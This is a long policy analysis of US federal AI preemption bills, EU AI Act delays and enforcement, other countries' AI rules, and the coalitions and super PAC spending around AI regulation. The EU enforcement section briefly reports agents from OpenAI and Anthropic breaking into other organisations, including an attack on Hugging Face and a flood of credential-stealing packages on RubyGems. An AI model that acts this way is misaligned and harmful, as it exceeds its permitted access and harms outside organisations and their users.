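The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, paired its federal duties with a freeze on state laws about AI development. Both would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trahan told Hendrix that the expiry date would force Congress to return to the subject. She contrasted it with Section 230, the 1996 law shielding websites from liability for users' posts, which Congress never had to re-examine. The shared date would also have given both sides something to trade in 2029, since developers would want to renew the freeze and safety advocates the duties. If Congress failed to agree, the states would get their powers back.

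Critics objected mostly to the breadth of the freeze. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law did in practice, whatever subject it claimed to regulate. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, a subject reserved for federal law. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by training their models differently. That possibility turned child safety groups against a bill about catastrophic risk. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

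The sponsors spent seven weeks on revisions and confined the clause to the three subjects the federal law would cover. In *What They're Saying*, a release from the Office of Lori Trahan, Bullock called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought passing it would be hard. ARI also judged it an improvement but still objected to preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

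The scope and timing of preemption remained problems. The sponsors wrote that the clause would bar "new" state obligations, which might seem to leave existing laws alone, but they also named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as its targets. A developer could sue over that ambiguity. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. If preemption began at once, states could be unable to act for six months while no federal standards existed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

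The July summary also gives no expiry date for preemption. If preemption is permanent, states can recover their powers only if both houses of Congress and a president agree. In December, some opponents still had the older terms in mind. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

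On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a new version with floor preemption. This version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might advance it without Obernolte.

A floor protects the strictest state laws but removes much of what Obernolte and the industry were getting in return. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, told the December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". A floor would set a common minimum, but companies would still have to monitor fifty legislatures.

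Congress would also have to explain how courts should decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law covers ten kinds of incident and allows 15 days to report them, while a state law covers five and allows 72 hours. A court comparing the laws clause by clause would keep the state's shorter deadline, but a court comparing them as a whole might find the state law preempted because it covers fewer incidents. Developers and states would probably spend years litigating such cases, which could make the rules less predictable than either a federal ceiling or the present state laws.

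### What happens if Congress does nothing

Bullock's main argument for a statute is that officials who fear a dangerous model will act whether or not a statute exists, and may act more harshly if it doesn't. His evidence is that on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a Mythos-class model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

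Congress did not write the export laws with frontier AI in mind, and Anthropic had no formal process for contesting the decision. Bullock thinks whether the restriction was wise depends on whose account of the model's vulnerability one believes, but he objects that the government was unprepared and had to rely on powers of doubtful legality.

The FRONTIER Act would limit such a decision. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but it would expire after 45 days, and the company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the company could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

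These powers would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies less than it seems to, because an administration could still act on much the same worry by citing other grounds, such as espionage or trade. The statute might therefore add a new power without replacing the old ones. Bullock's case is strongest if courts read the exclusivity clause broadly and officials respect it.

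If he is right, repeal could hurt a developer that would otherwise gain from it. In the light-rule version of the two-developer game, a firm with an unregulated rival gained 0.1 when its government repealed the law. Suppose an improvised shutdown would reduce that firm's payoff by 1, and only the law protects it from one. The firm then benefits from repeal only if the chance of a shutdown without the law is below 10%. These numbers are invented, but after June 2026 a developer can't treat that chance as zero. A company that would not defend a reporting duty alone might defend a law that also guaranteed a hearing and a time limit.

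The same example also gives a reason to distrust the bill. A Secretary who dislikes a particular company could use emergency powers against it, and even a provisional order could delay it by 45 days in a close race. By Gan's formula, that would improve a rival's odds by about 12%. The hearings and written findings reduce this danger, but the company might lose its lead before winning its case.

### The opening that Leicht predicted

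In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (autumn 2025), Leicht urged safety advocates and accelerationists to make a deal quickly. Advocates would get strong federal rules for frontier models, and accelerationists would get preemption that went somewhat beyond frontier safety. He thought both groups would lose influence as voters began to care about AI, because politicians would pay more attention to jobs and children than to catastrophic risk. He also warned advocates not to count on the midterm elections, because even a sympathetic Democratic majority would struggle to get a partisan bill through the Senate.

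Advocates who waited got better terms than he had proposed. The July bill combined audits with preemption on only three subjects, and Trahan's November version dropped even that preemption. But these better terms exist only in drafts, and models advanced a great deal while the advocates waited.

Leicht made a more detailed forecast early in 2026. He expected deadlock until the midterms, because Democrats could get the same law on better terms afterwards. An opening of about ten months would follow, starting when the new Congress met in January 2027 with many members eager to pass something on AI. It would close towards the end of 2027, as presidential candidates began to use the issue against one another and lost interest in settling it.

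| What Leicht expected | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No federal AI law before the midterms | Correct |
| Little AI policy of any kind before then | Wrong, because the White House restricted a leading model |
| Democrats hold out for better terms | Largely correct, though three of them sponsored the July compromise |
| Thin majorities, so that a few defectors can sink a bill | Wrong, because Democrats won comfortably |

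With at least 259 seats, House Democrats could lose 41 votes and still pass a bill without Republican help. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a final vote. The 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans, so Leicht's warning about partisan bills still applies there. To override a veto, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

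The bill's fate therefore depends largely on whether Trump would sign it. Leicht expected him to sign whatever compromise Congress reached, because a veto would embarrass Vice President Vance, who may run for president. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", which also suggests he would sign a compromise. But the White House has sought a single national standard for a year, and a bill with a floor would not create one. He has much less reason to sign Trahan's new version than the July bill.

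Procedure may use up part of the ten months. The sponsors' June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills plus the FRONTIER Act, Saxena reports. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. By then Trahan was rewriting it. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January must start again. A special panel on AI might have been quicker, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to keep control over the subject.

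Stricter bills will compete for attention. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several, including a proposal by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar to pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists. Rep. Ted Lieu wants to require developers to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have. Such bills could help the FRONTIER Act by making it look moderate to Republicans and companies that fear something tougher. They could equally persuade Democrats that a compromise asks too little. The law firm sees room for bipartisan agreement but calls the timing uncertain. At the December panel, Fiefia and Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, while Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how far it would go.

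Competition with China has so far neither secured nor blocked a national compromise. Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, argued in June that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. She was arguing for preemption, but she also sponsored audits and incident reports. Her argument helped bring Republicans into the compromise, but it offers little support for a version that leaves stricter state laws in place.

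### Whether a one-party law would last as long

Democrats could wait until 2029 and write the law they want if they then hold Congress and the presidency. They would still need 60 senators or a way around the filibuster. Budget bills need only a simple majority, but Senate rules limit them largely to taxes and spending, so a safety audit requirement would probably not qualify. Democrats could instead abolish the filibuster, but then the next Republican majority could repeal the law with 51 votes rather than the 60 usually needed while the filibuster is in place.

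The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, shows that a one-party law can survive. It became law in 2010 without any Republican votes in either house. Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017 and tried to repeal it, but the attempt failed in the Senate, 51 to 49. Later that year, they removed the penalty for going without insurance, so the law stayed in force but lost one of its main requirements.

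Millions of people would have lost insurance if Congress had repealed the entire Affordable Care Act. An AI safety law gives no one such an obvious benefit, so one passed by a single party would probably be easier to repeal.

Compromise doesn't guarantee that a law will hold either. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had support from both parties, but later Congresses weakened it. Bipartisan support makes repeal less likely because members of both parties would have to explain why they changed their minds. It does less to keep a law strict, since lawmakers can grant exceptions one at a time without renegotiating the whole law.

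Neglect could also weaken the FRONTIER Act. A Commerce Department official would write the minimum requirements, license the verifiers and decide whether to raise the thresholds. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If the department licensed no verifiers, the largest developers would have nobody to assess their precautions. State attorneys general who opted in could still sue a company that failed to publish a framework or report an incident, but they couldn't license verifiers.

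The difference between a ceiling and a floor matters most when officials neglect the law. If Congress repeals a federal law, its preemption clause goes too, and the states can act again. If officials ignore the law instead, a ceiling still blocks the states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill with a ceiling has a 40% chance of passing, a bill with a floor has a 20% chance, and officials would neglect either law 30% of the time.

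| | Bill with a ceiling | Bill with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Working federal law | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% |
| Neglected federal law that blocks the states | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 0% |
| State laws only | 60% | 86% |

The ceiling doubles the chance of a working federal law but brings a 12% risk of losing the state rules and getting almost nothing in exchange. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much better federal rules would be. Bullock thinks they could be far better. He points out that xAI meets California's requirements with a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. A federal official with the power to set minimum standards could reject such a document, if the department were willing to review it.

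## Do other governments loosen AI rules to compete?

The European Union postponed part of its AI law in 2026 but began on time to enforce the part that covers the most capable models. Britain and Canada have not passed the binding rules their governments once proposed. South Korea passed a law but promised not to fine anyone at first, and China has kept adding rules. These decisions are a race to the bottom only if governments made them in response to one another, and several have other explanations.

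### What the EU delayed and what it kept

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules on high-risk systems cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Its rules on general-purpose models are closer to the centrist package. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure them against attack and report serious incidents.

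A developer can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act.

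The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
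| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems would have begun. Some of its effects will outlast the delay, because systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that private employers first buy in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting the new requirements.

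The Omnibus also loosened some duties permanently. Companies must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI meant purely for convenience or efficiency, so fewer products count as high-risk. Machinery will follow its own product law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI safety requirements by August 2028.

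Other changes made the Act stricter. Violating the new ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, also gained sole responsibility for most systems that companies build on their own models. An article in the National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause in regulation.

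### The official reasons and the American pressure

The Omnibus's recitals, the numbered paragraphs before its legal provisions, attribute the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready and member states that were slow to set up their national authorities. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes how the EU presumes that a system built to its official standards meets the Act's requirements. Without the standards, companies would have to work out for themselves what a general duty to manage risk requires.

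The missing standards explain why there is a delay better than they explain its length. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have started the duties soon after the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This tells companies when they must be ready, but it also means the duties won't apply until December 2027 even if the standards are finished a year earlier.

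The recitals also mention competitiveness, chiefly to justify help for companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product laws. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) gives competitiveness more weight, tracing the retreat to companies' and policymakers' worries about it. Fortune reported in November 2025 that Meta and Alphabet had also warned that the Act's broad definition of high risk could discourage experimentation.

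No recital mentions the United States, although the US government was pressing the EU hard. The French research institute Ifri (2026) lists entry bans and tariff threats among the tools the Trump administration has used against European digital rules. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025) reported that American officials would not lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of those rules. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, refused.

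*Thrown under the omnibus*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argues that the Omnibus was itself an attempt to appease Washington. It says the attempt failed, because US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dismissed the proposal and demanded weaker versions of two other laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* notes that the Omnibus changed neither law.

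EU officials deny that American pressure led them to loosen AI rules. *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025) reports that when the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the aim was to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive. Her denial is weak evidence, since no official would want to admit giving in to pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that American lobbying for deregulation did influence how the EU carries out the AI Act.

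### Telling competition apart from other causes

A government may loosen a rule because it fears falling behind, but it may also be responding to a threat or fixing a rule that doesn't work. These causes need different remedies. An agreement between rivals could ease the fear of falling behind, but it would not help with a rule that is unworkable because a technical standard is late. Each cause is also likely to change the law in a different way.

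| Possible cause | What it predicts | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind in frontier AI | Weaker duties on frontier models | The duties stayed, and enforcement began on time |
| Threats from Washington | Weaker versions of the laws Washington objected to most | The Omnibus left both laws alone |
| Costs to ordinary businesses | Relief for smaller firms and for those facing overlapping rules | The Omnibus provides both |
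| Unfinished standards | A delay that ends when the standards are ready | Unknown until at least December 2027 |

The cost to ordinary businesses best explains why the EU loosened its AI rules, though the missing standards were also part of the reason. The EU is still competing, because it wants its companies to keep up with American ones. But this differs from a race to build the most capable AI, since nobody expected looser rules on hiring software to produce a better frontier model.

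A less flattering explanation for why the frontier duties survived is that they fall mostly on foreign companies, apart from Mistral, so keeping them put little burden on European industry. A government would face a harder choice if the duties fell on its own leading developers. American developers also have some leverage in Brussels. Axios reported that Europe softened its position because it wanted access to Mythos, and pressure of that kind would not appear in a law's recitals.

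The end of 2027 will be a better test of whether the EU is loosening its rules to compete. If it postpones the duties again when the standards are ready, its official reason for the first delay, that the standards were not ready, will no longer apply. Another delay would probably pass easily. Parliament adopted its position on the first one by 569 votes to 45, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026).

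### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them in the EU, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

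The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. Some covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, so a Chinese developer that wants European customers can't assume it will avoid scrutiny under the Act.

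The AI Office also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). No fine is publicly known, and such requests normally come before any formal proceedings.

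Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies could challenge that reading in court.

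The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) explains that a "serious incident" must involve death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding on companies or courts.

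OpenAI reported to the AI Office that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Officials therefore learned of one attack through the European rule, but the rule left OpenAI room to decide that the other incident did not have to be reported.

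The AI Office may struggle to follow up on what it learns. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Still, its leaders have not cited competition as a reason to hold back, and Virkkunen has said that fierce global competition creates a clear danger that companies will release products without enough testing (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

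### Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada

Most other governments have few large AI developers of their own. CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, groups Britain, Canada and Japan among the "middle powers" in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026). The report finds that middle powers tend to favour international harmonisation and soft law, meaning guidance without penalties.

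Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won that year's election, but no bill has followed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is fairly direct evidence that competition delayed the rules, though it comes from unnamed sources. A simpler difficulty, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, is that the government cannot agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

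In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would legislate wherever necessary. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that he had announced no new legal power, timetable or duty on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). He did promise to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If the reporting duty applies to AI developers, Britain will have adopted one of the main centrist rules without a frontier AI bill.

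Narayan also announced that Britain's AI Security Institute had resumed testing frontier models, which the Trump administration had prevented for a time. A country that relies on voluntary access can lose it when another government objects. The EU has a legal right to demand access, but a company under conflicting pressure from Brussels and Washington might withdraw its model from Europe.

South Korea has gone further than Britain in regulating AI. Its AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks and to prepare for safety incidents. The government said it would impose no fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adapt. The pause probably changed little, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue earns in about 20 minutes.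 Governments often delay fines when a law is new, so the pause may be routine, but it may also reflect South Korea's goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers.

Japan had no general AI law before 2025, so the one it passed that year did not loosen earlier rules. Under the law, companies must cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harm and offer guidance, but there are no fines. The government said it wanted to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world, and competition seems to have kept the law light from the start.

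Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have put binding duties on high-impact AI systems. The bill lapsed for domestic political reasons in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended early, but the government then chose not to revive it. A few months after the bill lapsed, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, made an unusually plain statement of the erosion argument, saying that regulation was hard to make work if the United States and China would not accept constraints.

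### China as a regulator

China has been more aggressive than the United States in adopting AI laws, as Werbach (2025) observes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. It keeps a compulsory registry of algorithms and assesses public chatbots before companies can launch them. American politicians who oppose AI rules often talk as if Chinese developers had none.

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to use lawful training data, protect personal information and prevent content that the state forbids. Services able to influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Among other tests, the accompanying technical standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

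In July 2026, China added binding rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The December 2025 draft would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over when a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable their custom human-like agents before the rules took effect. Under the third test of durability, this is clearer evidence of changed conduct than any US state law has produced so far.

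Chinese rules, however, mostly address different risks. They protect the state's control over information and, increasingly, users who might become dependent on a chatbot. None of these measures requires a developer to publish a plan for preventing its models from helping with biological weapons or escaping its control. The 2023 rules also exempt research and models that a company does not offer to the public, including powerful systems used only inside a laboratory. They also don't cover a Chinese model that someone downloads and runs in another country.

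An American developer can fairly say that its Chinese rivals do not face the same frontier duties, but regulation also burdens those rivals. The review that delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot was a far greater burden than publishing a safety plan would have been.

China's government has also loosened rules to help its industry. The first draft of its generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. The final version, three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, added the exemption for research and encouraged innovation. China included a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. Its leaders, like those of other governments, evidently want both control over AI and fast development.

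### Mostly divergence

Governments are diverging on AI rules more than they are loosening them together. The EU delayed some duties but kept its frontier rules, Britain and Japan rely mainly on cooperation, and China regulates heavily for its own reasons. None of them has repealed a duty on frontier developers that was already in force. But only the EU and South Korea had broad duties of that kind, and both laws are too new for the lack of repeals to prove much.

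Competition has had more influence on rules that governments had not yet adopted, where a count of repeals would not capture it. Canada did not revive its bill, Britain has not introduced one, and China softened its first draft. Among US states, New York cut back its law and Utah dropped its bill before either took effect.

The incidents of 2026 have instead led some governments to seek more information from developers, while the race between the United States and China has continued. Britain proposed its reporting duty after the incidents, and the EU used its new powers to ask about them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's government has ordered officials to recommend a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report.

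Lighter AI rules could still spread worldwide even if no government repeals its existing ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the European, Chinese and Indian approaches as competing products and predicts that developing countries will choose mainly by what a system costs to adopt. India's approach, which builds public digital infrastructure and regulates lightly around it, is presented as the cheapest. If many countries choose it, the EU's rules could stay as strict as they are now but cover a smaller share of the world's AI users.

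## Who supports and who resists moderate AI rules

A moderate rule needs people who will defend it when a company or an official wants it weakened. In the United States, large majorities support the idea of AI rules, but few people treat them as a top priority. Groups with strong views often care more about something else, such as which government writes the rules or where companies build data centres.

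### What each group wants

The last column of this table is partly inference from what each group has accepted or refused so far.

| Group | What it mainly wants | What it might accept in return |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | One predictable set of rules | Safety plans, incident reports and, for some, outside audits |
| Technology investors and trade groups | A federal law that overrides state laws | Light federal duties |
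| AI safety organisations | Binding standards and independent audits | Some preemption, though they disagree about how much |
| Consumer groups | Protection from present harms | Very little preemption |
| Unions | Protection for jobs and limits on monitoring at work | Almost any frontier rule, since it isn't their priority |
| State legislators | The power to keep passing AI laws | A federal minimum that they can exceed |
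| Security conservatives | A secure lead over China | Duties on companies that protect the lead |
| Populists of left and right | Less power for technology companies, and fewer data centres | Little that a frontier safety law could offer |
| AI company employees | The means to slow down and to raise the alarm | Some speed, if rivals slow down too |

Although OpenAI has backed state audit bills, its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Meta has its own super PACs, one to support California candidates who favour lenient rules and one to fight strict laws in other states (Urwin, *These Super PACs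 Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*).

Some business leaders outside the AI industry disagree with the investors. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports and for government power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, ARI and the conservative Institute for Family Studies all want the government to set binding safety standards, require independent audits and leave stricter state laws in place. The members of this broad alliance joined for different reasons. A group that worries mainly about children and chatbots could leave if Congress offered a strong child safety law, even one that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

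Unions have sometimes supported frontier safety rules. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024. But rules for preventing catastrophes don't protect actors from companies that copy their voices. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have campaigned for laws that keep a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and a politician would be more likely to win their support with such a law than with audits of AI developers.

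AI company employees are few, but they know more about the dangers than almost anyone else and are hard to replace. More than 1,100 industry insiders signed the July statement on pacing AI development. In September, a former Anthropic researcher accused developers of "gambling with our lives", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. But many employees also hold shares in their companies, so they would lose money if a rival overtook their employer.

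### Divisions within both parties

Republicans often say that America must win the AI race, but they mean different things by it. Leicht, in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, distinguishes four meanings:

- *Military victory* is decisive supremacy, achieved through a government-led project.
- *Diplomatic victory* is a technological lead that the United States uses to win concessions from other countries.
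- *Economic victory* is rapid growth from selling American chips and AI systems abroad.
- *Cultural victory* is a world that runs mostly on American models and absorbs American values from them.

Republicans who want a military or diplomatic lead have more reason to support some moderate rules than those who mainly want exports, because a foreign government could erase that lead by stealing a model's weights. Leicht also expected conservatives to divide over whether to protect jobs from AI and how far to trust technology companies that many of them accuse of censorship.

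These differences became public in September 2026. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* reported that Trump called "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" the only guardrail AI needs. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reported that he also warned that restrictions could benefit China. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was already investigating OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and three House Republicans, including Obernolte, joined seven Democrats in a letter asking the House to take up AI safety legislation immediately.

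Some populist conservatives have broken with the White House over data centres. One group, Humans First, chaired by longtime Tea Party figure Amy Kremer, wants an "America First AI policy". People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group has any influence with it (*AI scrambles the political map*). Conservative outlets have disowned the group, and critics accuse it of being a front for the left, so it may not represent many Republicans.

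Leicht thought no major question about AI had yet divided the left in the same way, but he wrote before Democrats began arguing over preemption and data centres. Governor Hochul ordered a one-year pause on new data centres in New York, the first statewide moratorium in the country. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive who had proposed a three-year moratorium, is campaigning for a law that would extend the pause.

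Trahan met similar opposition in Massachusetts after publishing the June draft with Obernolte. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive movement Indivisible asked her to reconsider the draft's freeze on state laws. She replied that states would keep control over how people use AI, including in cases of discrimination and consumer harm. She later moved to floor preemption, which gave these critics most of what they wanted but lost her Obernolte's support.

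The strongest cross-party group in Congress so far is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched on 19 November. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer lead it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to help write bills and, after a serious incident, to convene developers, officials and independent experts to brief Congress. That could keep lawmakers interested in a subject most would otherwise follow only during a crisis.

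Members risk little by joining a caucus, however. Overriding a veto in the next House would take more than four times as many Republicans as have joined.

### The letter from 203 state legislators

On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) wrote to Congress asking it to remove the preemption of state laws from the Great American AI Act. They warned that the freeze would keep legislators from acting while AI advanced quickly.

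The almost even split is good evidence that opposition to preemption crosses party lines, but weaker evidence of support for frontier safety rules. State legislators have an interest in protecting their powers, whatever they want to do with them. One signatory might want an audit law like Illinois's, while another might want only to regulate chatbots for children. The signatories also make up less than 3% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, and they were objecting to the broad freeze in the June draft, which the sponsors narrowed a month later.

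Even so, these legislators could be useful defenders of moderate rules. A Republican member of Congress may find it easier to resist the White House if Republicans in their state's legislature take the same position. The alliance would probably stay united against a federal ceiling on state laws. If Congress proposed a floor instead, the alliance's members would no longer have a common reason to object, and they might disagree about how strict the federal duties should be.

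### What the election money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal campaign finance records, found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this (42%) on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan.

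The table shows some of the larger or more closely watched bets. Its figures come from Stan; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil*; and Molly White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some amounts differ between sources. White, for example, puts South Carolina spending at nearly $4.1 million.

| Race | Network and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
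| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
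| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) in the primaries | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

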